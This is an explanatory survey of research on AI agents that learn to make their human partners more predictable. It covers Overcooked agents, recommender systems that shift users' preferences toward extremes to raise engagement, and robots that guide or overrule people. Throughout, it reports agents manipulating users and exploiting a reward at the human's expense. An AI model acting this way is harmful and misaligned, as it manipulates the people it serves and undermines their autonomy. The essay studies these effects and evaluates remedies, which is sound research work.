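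Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1 and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. A learner that predicts each number's mean has a loss of 2 per step on average. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number has an average loss of about 1.25 on that number and 0 on the second, so its total is only about 1.25. Ordinary training doesn't find this strategy because it adjusts each prediction to reduce only the current error, and the lower loss on the second number comes one step later.

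The researchers then added population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. Some of the stubborn Overcooked agents were trained the same way. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 has lower losses afterward, so it is more likely to be kept and copied. Although only the method of selecting learners had changed, not the loss function, learners trained this way often failed the test, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements.

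A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero, so the agent was supposed to defect, but population-based training again led many agents to cooperate.

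Some agents cooperated even without population-based training. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, led to cooperation in 10 of 30 runs with a particular starting setup. The agent usually repeated its last move, so its estimates mixed up the effect of the current move with that of the previous one. An objective that covers only the current round therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore its influence on later rounds.

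Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes the next step easier leaves that benefit to whichever learner arrives next. In the kitchen, an agent that had blocked the way for three laps would have to work with a different cook. Context swapping brought the unwanted behavior close to its ordinary level in both tests. With ten learners and the shortest interval, however, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

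It didn't work in a more complicated simulation of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender predicted which article each user would click and put it at the top. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. With population-based training, the recommender's accuracy rose faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically until a single type dominated.

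Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes when combined with population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit population-based training because the copies of the site drift apart, so the best recommendations differ between copies. The same problem would arise with a human partner, since an agent can't rotate among identical copies of a person.

The recommender could also become more accurate without making any individual simpler. If users who are hard to predict leave, the remaining audience is easier to predict on average. An agent with a single partner can't become more accurate this way.

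### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known claim that this already happens. In his book *Human Compatible*, he argues that a social media algorithm trained to maximize clicks does best by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so the algorithm learns to push users toward more extreme views.

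A small example shows why the incentive could exist. Suppose a site can show a left-wing or a right-wing article, and a user clicks on the first with probability $p$ and on the second with probability $1-p$. The site's best click rate is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. It is lowest, at 50 percent, for a user with no preference, and rises to 90 percent if $p$ reaches either 0.9 or 0.1. If it takes $m$ recommendations without a click to move an undecided user that far, doing so increases the expected total number of clicks when more than $2.25m$ recommendations remain. Unlike the agent in the two-direction game, the site does equally well whichever way the user moves.

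But a more predictable user doesn't necessarily click more. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and worth nothing to the site. Russell's argument therefore requires that users who are easier to predict also click more on what the site can offer them.

In several simulations, a learner has discovered such a strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, had a program recommend 30 articles to each simulated user, choosing each article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Users who were shown articles from the opposing side became more likely to click on articles from their own, an effect the researchers based on studies of polarization. With a left-wing user, the program learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out the user's views. It then showed mainly right-wing articles,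 which the user rarely clicked, and later benefited from the user's stronger preference for left-wing ones. It exploited the effect with every type of user except the centrist.

This is unsurprising given the click probabilities. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Neither probability could exceed 75 percent. If the user's views didn't change, 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing articles were enough to reach the maximum, the program would get 0.8 clicks from those and 16.5 from the remaining 22, for a total of 17.3.

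Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a useful test for whether a recommender exploits its influence. It does if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations couldn't change the user's preferences. A recommender that changes people's tastes only as a side effect of showing them what they already like would not count. They also criticize Krueger and colleagues for using algorithms that don't represent current recommenders. But Kasirzadeh and Evans themselves used a simple form of Q-learning, chosen because it provably converges on the best policy, and large commercial systems have no such guarantee.

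Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested predictability more directly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Their simulated users chose less randomly when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove users to one small region of possible preferences. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree, and scored 5.71 for engagement compared with 7.49 for the long-term one.

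Carroll and colleagues then penalized the long-term recommender for moving users away from their original preferences or from the way those preferences would have changed under random recommendations. Users stayed much closer to both, and engagement fell to 5.28. So in this simulation, the recommender's advantage depended on changing users' preferences. But Carroll and colleagues designed the environment so that the recommender would act on its incentive to change them, and they say this will not be true of all real settings.

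The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* gives the main objection, which is that current systems probably don't do what Russell describes, though a sufficiently sophisticated one would. Making a person more predictable is hard, so noise may hide any gain, which is probably small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing preferences from providing information. A recommender that introduces someone to a new channel is likely to get clicks on the follow-up videos, even though the person's tastes haven't changed.

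The first part of this objection is that a real system might not find the strategy. Recommenders often learn from records of what an earlier system showed. If that system showed an opposing article 5 percent of the time, independently of what came before, eight in a row would appear in about one of every 26 billion eight-article sequences. A method that can combine parts of different records depends less on such rare runs, but it still has to connect a click today with an article from weeks ago.

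Many recommenders have also been trained to satisfy users' current tastes, which should hide the incentive. But Carroll and colleagues note that training for long-term engagement has become more common, and Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that even short-sighted training may not be enough to hide it. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version of its recommender does best over several months is selecting among learners somewhat as population-based training does, so it could unintentionally favor versions that make users easier to serve.

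Evidence from deployed systems does little to show whether agents learn to simplify their partners without being told to. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live tests of reinforcement learning in YouTube's recommender that changed watch time by less than 1 percent. The tests compared successive improvements to one component, and the published plot covers only five days. They show no large, quick gain from changing users, but they could easily have missed a slow change in people's tastes.

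Krueger and colleagues cite two older field studies of related effects. A 2014 study by Nguyen and co-workers found that the options a recommender offered people narrowed over time, though a person's tastes can stay broad while the options narrow. Flaxman and Goel's 2015 study of 50,000 American internet users found that social media and search engines were associated with more exposure to opposing views but also with greater ideological distance between users. As Krueger and colleagues describe them, neither study shows that individuals became more predictable or that a recommender had learned to make them so.

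In the laboratory study *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), a recommendation system's predictions changed how people rated songs. Participants saw a prediction of whether they would like a song, listened to it and then rated it. Predictions of dislike had more influence when participants trusted the system more. This supports the first of the four conditions, that the agent's actions change the partner's later behavior, but the study didn't measure whether people's choices became more predictable.

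People can also resist being steered. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who know that content influences them and so consume less of it. In the model, these users could prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions and still benefit from the platform. If real users behave this way, steering them reduces engagement, which weakens the recommender's incentive to do it.

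Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice had "yet to be measured", and neither the YouTube tests nor the 2025 studies measure it. Russell's argument is sound as a description of an incentive that a capable, long-term learner could discover, but it remains unproven as a claim about what recommenders have already done to people. His claim that they helped bring about a resurgence of fascism goes far beyond this evidence.

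## When does the human pay, and when do both gain?

A convention can raise the joint reward and still leave the human worse off. The score in Overcooked doesn't measure how hard the human works, whether they like the work or what they learn from it. It also doesn't measure whether they can still change their approach, or whether their habits are useful with another partner.

Suppose the human in the two-direction game loses $c$ points on each clockwise lap, perhaps because it strains a bad knee. The joint reward doesn't include this loss, so the human's own payoff is the joint reward minus the loss. At first, the human picks a direction by coin toss and the agent always walks clockwise. The pair averages 5 points per lap, and the human loses $c$ points on half the laps.

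| Situation | Joint reward | Human's payoff | If $c = 2$ | If $c = 6$ | If $c = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsettled | 5 | $5 - c/2$ | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Clockwise convention | 10 | $10 - c$ | 8 | 4 | −2 |
| Counterclockwise convention | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If $c$ is below 4, the clockwise convention is best for both the human and the score. Between 4 and 10, the human gains by settling on clockwise but would gain more from counterclockwise. Above 10, the clockwise convention leaves the human worse off than the coin toss did, although the joint reward has doubled.

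Whether the human gains or loses therefore depends on the baseline. When $c$ is 6, an agent that settles the pair on clockwise doubles the human's payoff compared with unsettled play, but the human gets 2 points per lap less than they would by walking counterclockwise. A designer who only compares scores before and after will miss that loss.

Another baseline is an agent that can foresee the coin toss. The human's payoff is then $8 - c/2$, which is 3 points more than in unsettled play for any $c$. The human gets the whole gain from prediction because their own behavior hasn't changed. The clockwise convention is better for the human than this baseline only if $c$ is below 4.

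Following a convention also doesn't show that the human likes it. If the agent always walks clockwise, the human gets $10 - c$ by following and nothing by going the other way, so anyone with $c$ below 10 does best to follow, even if they would much rather walk counterclockwise. The people who gave way to stubborn agents in Coordination Ring may have been in this position. If $c$ is above 10, the human does better to walk counterclockwise and get nothing, so the agent would have to block that route to keep them walking clockwise. The result wouldn't be a convention in Lewis's sense, because the human would no longer prefer to conform when the agent does.

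### Four tests of a convention

An obvious test is whether the human would choose the convention if they knew the alternatives and what each would cost them. The clockwise convention fails this test when $c$ is above 4. Asking people whether things have improved since the agent arrived isn't enough, because someone with $c = 6$ would truthfully say yes.

The human should also be able to leave a convention without losing much. Suppose someone with a cost of 6 starts walking counterclockwise, and the agent takes $m$ laps to follow. The human gives up 4 points per lap while waiting and gains 2 points per lap afterward, so they come out ahead only if more than $3m$ laps remain when they switch. That means more than three laps if the agent follows after one, and more than 30 if it takes ten. If the agent never follows, the human can't reach the better convention.

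A third test is whether the human shares in the benefit. In the table, the human values every point of joint reward, but a cook on a fixed wage may get nothing for the extra soup. If the human receives a share $s$ of the joint reward, they gain from moving from unsettled play to the clockwise convention only if $c$ is below $10s$. With a 20 percent share, that limit falls from 10 to 2.

Finally, the human should keep skills that are useful elsewhere. Suppose walking clockwise is no harder than walking counterclockwise, but the human's other colleagues all walk counterclockwise. Walking clockwise with the agent earns 4 more points per lap than walking counterclockwise with it. If the human then walks clockwise out of habit with everyone else, they lose 6 points on each of those laps. They lose overall if they spend more than 40 percent of their laps with other colleagues. The agent's score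 doesn't include any of the points lost with those colleagues.

The tests can give conflicting results. For example, a cook may reasonably accept a routine that is hard to leave if they gain enough from it, and someone on a one-day job may not care which habits they pick up.

### Robots that follow, guide or overrule

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, studied how far a robot should go along with a person who has chosen a worse option. The person used a joystick to direct a robot arm toward one of two bottles on a table. The person might prefer one bottle while the robot had information that the other was better, for example because the person's choice was too heavy.

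A robot that maximizes only task performance will ignore the person's joystick, because the joystick inputs don't move anything themselves. But when a robot and a person carry a table, the robot has to take account of the person, since the table won't move if they push in opposite directions. A shared score therefore protects the person's preferences only to the extent that the person can hinder the task.

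Nikolaidis and colleagues added a penalty for every step on which the robot seems to be pursuing a different goal from the person. They also gave the robot a model in which a person who sees the robot heading for another goal switches to that goal with probability $\alpha$, called the person's adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. The robot begins by moving straight ahead, between the two bottles, and estimates $\alpha$ from how the person responds.

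Suppose the better bottle is worth 10 points, the person's bottle is worth 6, each step of disagreement subtracts 1, and reaching either bottle takes eight steps. If the person never switches, insisting on the better bottle earns $10 - 8 = 2$ points, which is less than 6, so the robot follows the person. If the person has a one-half chance of switching at each step, the robot expects about two steps of disagreement. Insisting then earns about 8 points, so the robot guides the person to the better bottle.

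*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the results of an experiment with 51 people that compared this robot with one that always followed the person and one that never adapted.

| Robot | Task performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the person | Lowest | High |
| Guides people who adapt and follows those who don't | Higher, because many people adapted | Comparable |
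| Always goes to the better bottle | Highest, by definition | Lower |

A designer who looked only at performance would choose the robot that ignores people. The adaptive robot seems to get part of the gain without losing trust. But it responds to how readily people give way, whatever their reason. Someone persuaded that the other bottle is better has a high $\alpha$, and so does someone who dislikes arguing with a machine. The robot guides both of them, while a stubborn person gets their own way. In the two-direction game, a human with a cost of 6 would look adaptable to a clockwise agent, because following it is their best response.

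Still, people can be wrong about what is good for them, and some will want to be guided. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe users who choose an unstable grasp or stack a heavy item on a fragile one. A human with a cost of 2 who has only walked counterclockwise gets 6 points per lap and would get 8 if an agent led them the other way. An agent that always follows would leave this person with the worse convention, even though they prefer it only because they don't know the alternative.

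Guidance can also teach. In another model that Nikolaidis and colleagues describe, the human may learn which actions work best by watching what the robot does and what happens. The robot can choose actions for what they reveal, and may even fail on purpose to show the person that a method doesn't work. Someone who learns why the heavy bottle should wait can use that knowledge with another robot or alone, unlike someone who has only learned that the arm won't go left. Researchers could detect this difference by taking the robot away and watching what people did next, but not by asking them to rate their trust.

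### Would people keep the partner?

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) measured more directly whether people benefit from an agent. After one round with an agent, 301 participants chose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. They earned money for their points, so the choice could affect how much they earned.

The game was Coins, in which two players of different colors collect coins of those two colors. In this version, any coin earns the collector 3 points. The other player gets 2 points if the coin is the collector's color and nothing otherwise. McKee and colleagues trained some agents to care only about their own score and others to value both players' scores. They also made a "trembling" version of each kind of agent, which had half of its chosen moves replaced.

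How warm an agent seemed predicted people's choices better than their score did. A model based on perceived warmth and competence had a fit of 0.24, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.10 for a model based on score. Each additional point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would keep the agent, while perceived competence had no clear effect.

In two earlier experiments with 200 other people, participants preferred the trembling selfish agent to the steady selfish one. The trembling added unstructured variation to the agent's behavior, but it also made the agent worse at taking other people's coins. So people don't seem to value predictability in a partner for its own sake, and may prefer an erratic partner if they don't like what the steady one does.

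Coins isn't a shared-reward game, and warmth may matter less in Overcooked, where an agent can't take points from its partner. The method carries over better than the result, but the choice has to include the right alternatives, because keeping a partner shows only that the partner is better than the other options offered. Suppose the human in the two-direction game can either keep the clockwise agent or work alone for 4 points. Someone with a cost of 5 will keep the agent and get 5 points, although they would get 6 with an agent that walked counterclockwise.

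### Acting as predicted

A human may also give up reward because they think an agent can predict them. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take two boxes or only the second one. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The AI had already made its prediction, so taking both boxes always earned $1 more than taking only the second.

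In the first experiment, 41 percent of people gave up the guaranteed dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 percent when they thought a random device had filled the box. In the second, 42 to 45 percent gave it up with the AI and about 15 percent with the random device. The research program's four experiments had 1,305 participants in total.

Naito and Shirado report that people's choices reduced earnings by 10.7 to 42.9 percent compared with always taking both boxes. About 43 percent of people in the AI conditions gave up a dollar, so the average loss was 43 cents per person. This loss is 10.7 percent of the $4 available if the AI always predicts one box, and 42.9 percent of the $1 available if it always predicts two.

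Giving up the dollar isn't necessarily a mistake, because a person may treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. Taking one box then has the higher expected value if the AI is accurate enough. With an accuracy of $q$ for both choices, taking one box earns $3q$ on average and taking both earns $4 - 3q$, so one box is better when $q$ is above two thirds. In the second experiment, participants put the AI's accuracy at only 62 to 63 percent on average, and those who took one box held similar beliefs to those who took two, so most of them probably weren't making this calculation.

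In the fourth experiment, people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each. The program never changed its prediction for a given person, but its accuracy rose from 51 to 59 percent because people changed their choices. The rise came mainly from people predicted to take two boxes, who increasingly did so. Taking both earned them a dollar they would otherwise have missed, so becoming more predictable was good for them here. Even so, 31 percent still took one box in the last round.

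None of these experiments had a working predictor or a shared task. They show that believing they have been predicted can change people's behavior in a way that leaves them worse off, but they don't show that this happens when people work with an agent. The effect also isn't specific to AI. In hypothetical scenarios such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice in 27 percent of cases when the predictor was an AI and in 37 percent when it was a human expert.

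### Predicting people as they are

The remedies preserve different gains. The table compares four arrangements in the two-direction game for humans with costs of 2 and 6.

| Arrangement | Joint reward | Human's payoff if $c = 2$ | Human's payoff if $c = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tosses a coin, agent always walks clockwise | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Human tosses a coin, agent foresees the result | 8 | 7 | 5 |
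| Agent always walks clockwise, human knows this and follows | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Human chooses a direction for good, agent follows | 10 if $c = 2$, 6 if $c = 6$ | 8 | 6 |

Better prediction raises both humans' payoffs without either having to change. The human with a cost of 2 misses the further gain from settling on clockwise, but better prediction can't push the human with a cost of 6 into the wrong convention.

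Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, show how an agent can fail when it doesn't expect people to have their own preferences. They built an Overcooked kitchen where a soup needs either three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are farther away, so onion soup earns more per game. An agent trained with partners who had all learned to make onion soup kept adding onions to pots that a human had started filling with tomatoes. Mixed soups are worthless, so the human wasted the effort and the pair earned nothing from the pot.

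To prevent this, Yu and colleagues had many of the training partners maximize a hidden reward instead of the game's score. The hidden reward assigned random weights to events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, so these partners had a variety of odd preferences. The final agent trained with them and with other partners that maximized only the score. With a scripted partner that always put tomatoes in the pot, it averaged 278 points, while agents from three other training methods averaged 16 to 23.

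Sixty volunteers then played with the agents, divided among five kitchens. In free play, they clearly preferred the agent trained with hidden rewards. In the onion-and-tomato kitchen, it was the only agent that ever added a tomato to a pot that already had tomatoes in it. When people chose to make onion soup, it scored 340 points, within the range of the other agents' scores, so learning to accommodate people who wanted to use tomatoes had lowered the score with onion-makers little or not at all.

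But this agent still maximizes the game's score. It helps with tomato soup because its training partners would have made tomato soup whatever it did. If those partners had given up on tomatoes after enough spoiled pots, the agent might have learned to spoil the pots. As with the robot arm, the agent goes along with the human's preference because it expects the human not to give way.

An agent could instead ask the human about their cost, $c$. Suppose $c$ is equally likely to be 2 or 10. If the agent doesn't know which, counterclockwise is the best convention for the human on average, and gives them 6 points per lap. If the agent asks and gets an honest answer, the pair can walk clockwise when $c$ is 2, which gives the human 8 points, and counterclockwise when it is 10, which gives them 6. Asking therefore raises the human's average from 6 to 7 points per lap. It helps only if the agent's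 objective includes the human's cost. Otherwise the agent would choose clockwise whatever the answer, because clockwise always gives the higher joint reward.

### Making the agent the predictable one

A pair can also coordinate better if the human can predict the agent. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate program to predict an Overcooked agent's next three moves from the last ten steps of the game. The screen showed the predicted moves as arrows and icons. The method doesn't change the agent, so it can be added to one whose workings nobody understands.

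Each of 87 participants played with two agents in five layouts, with arrows showing real predictions of the agent's moves, arrows showing random ones, or no arrows. Real predictions raised the score in four of the layouts. The exception was a large kitchen with an obvious division of labor, where the players rarely crossed paths. Random predictions didn't help, so the gain came from the information about the agent's moves, not from having arrows on the screen.

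When people played, the predictor was correct about 60 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the layout and the agent. It was usually less accurate than in tests with other programs, possibly because people led the agent into situations that weren't in the predictor's training data.

People with real predictions felt better able to tell what the agent was about to do, but they weren't more satisfied with the agent. We would expect this if the display helped people keep out of the agent's way. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent takes the lower route to the serving area even though the human is standing in it, and the human can use the display's arrows to avoid blocking the agent. Someone who prefers the lower route can avoid a collision this way, but they still have to give up the route, and they can't learn from the display whether the agent would have accepted another arrangement.

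Instead of explaining a stubborn agent, Jiang, Croft and Burke (2026), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, trained one to respond visibly to its partner. They added a bonus to the agent's reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r + \phi\,\big[H(A \mid \text{own history}) - H(A \mid \text{both histories})\big]$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $A$ is the agent's next action and $\phi$ sets the size of the bonus. The difference in brackets, called transfer entropy, measures how much the partner's recent behavior helps predict the agent's next action beyond what the agent's own history already predicts. If the human tosses a coin each lap and the agent copies the human's previous direction, the transfer entropy is 1 bit. If the agent always walks clockwise, it is zero. The human can also easily steer an agent that copies, moving the pair to either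 convention after waiting a single lap.

Jiang and colleagues tested the bonus in a corridor where two players walk toward each other, each with a randomly assigned goal of meeting or passing. When two simulated agents had the same goal and neither had the bonus, they succeeded in 64 percent of rounds. The rate was 77 percent when one agent had the bonus, 92 percent when both did, and 51 percent when one agent got a penalty for being influenced.

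The effects were much smaller with people. In an online experiment with 26 participants, the odds of success in rounds with a shared goal were about 25 percent higher with the influenceable agent than with the penalized one. Neither differed significantly from the ordinary agent. With a physical robot and 21 participants, the advantage of the influenceable robot over the penalized one was not quite statistically significant. In a driving simulation, a strong bonus made the agent's car drive faster and closer to others, which led to more collisions. A car can apparently earn the bonus by getting into situations where it has to react to others, which other drivers wouldn't want.

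*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of mutual gain. In its game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both want to cross an intersection first. Each starts with 50 points and loses some by speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gets another 50, but in a collision the vehicle's player loses 100 points and the pedestrian's player loses 150. The players have separate scores, so we can see who benefits, and the penalty for changing speed captures some of the effort that a shared score for soups would leave out.

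Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 games between people and trained a network to predict at each moment whether the pedestrian would cross first, the vehicle would, or they would collide. The entropy of this prediction fell early in the best games, so the outcome was soon clear, but stayed high until late in games that ended in a collision. Successful players also tended to take complementary roles, with one claiming priority and the other yielding, and to give priority to whoever had the advantage in position or speed.

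The researchers put these three principles into the instructions for a language model and trained a faster program to imitate its decisions. People who played with this program averaged 68 points, more than with any other program in the test. That is close to the 75 they would average if they crossed first half the time and never had to change speed. The pair's total was 43 percent higher than in games between people, and the program itself also scored higher than people had.

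The human benefits here too, at least in points, and neither side has to behave the same way every time. Who goes first can change with the starting positions and speeds, and the outcome is predictable because both sides respond to them. But we can't credit the whole gain to predictability, because the program that people played with used all three principles. In tests against recordings of people, predictability alone reduced the estimated risk of a collision. But when each program played with a copy of itself, those without the principle about advantage scored lower, because two identical programs had no agreed way to decide which should yield.

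### Limiting influence and keeping options open

A designer could also penalize the agent for influencing the human. Jiang and colleagues' penalty instead discourages the human's influence on the agent. Reversing the formula would measure how much the agent's history adds to a prediction of the human's next action. But if the agent walks clockwise on every lap, its history has no variation and adds nothing to the prediction. The transfer entropy is then zero, even if the human has given up walking counterclockwise because of the agent. The reversed penalty would not penalize the stubborn agents in Coordination Ring, but it would discourage an agent from signaling where it is going.

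A penalty based on how far the human has moved from some baseline, like the recommender penalty of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, would catch the stubborn agent. But someone has to choose the baseline, and the wrong one blocks changes that the human would welcome. If the baseline is the coin toss, a strong enough penalty prevents the human with a cost of 2 from settling on clockwise. They then get 4 points per lap, or 7 if the agent can foresee the toss, instead of 8. The penalty preserves the gain from prediction but gives up the gain from changed behavior, including the human's share.

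Another approach is to reward the agent for preserving the human's options. *AvE* (2020) proposes assistance based on empowerment, which measures how much control a person's actions give them over what happens next. If the human can walk clockwise or counterclockwise, their choice leads to one of two distinguishable outcomes, so their empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent blocks one direction, their empowerment falls to zero. Someone who chooses to walk clockwise on every lap while both directions are open has zero action entropy but still has 1 bit of empowerment. Empowerment can therefore distinguish a person who has chosen a simple routine from one who has no alternative.

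*AvE* reports good results from a user study with Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The agent doesn't need to know the person's goal, so the method is attractive when preferences are unknown. However, empowerment counts outcomes without regard to their value, so an agent could preserve every option and still make all but one of them worthless. For example, if the agent always walks clockwise but leaves the other way clear, the human can still choose between two outcomes, but one of them earns nothing.

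Keeping a valuable option open usually lowers the joint reward somewhat. Suppose the human's knee hurts one day in five, and on those days a clockwise lap lowers the human's payoff by 12 points. If the two always go clockwise, the joint reward is 10 and the human's average payoff is 7.6. If the agent follows when the human switches to counterclockwise on bad days, the joint reward falls to 9.2, but the human's average payoff rises to 9.2. An agent trained only on joint reward would have a reason to remove this option.

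People may also value control for its own sake. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports an experiment with 24 people in which giving a robot more autonomy reduced their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what happened. Many designers of such systems assume that users want more help whenever it improves performance. The experiment let users adjust the balance between their own commands and the robot's at any point during a task, which showed how much help they chose. An Overcooked agent could offer a similar setting for how readily it gives way, so that a cook with a bad knee could lead on some days and follow on others.
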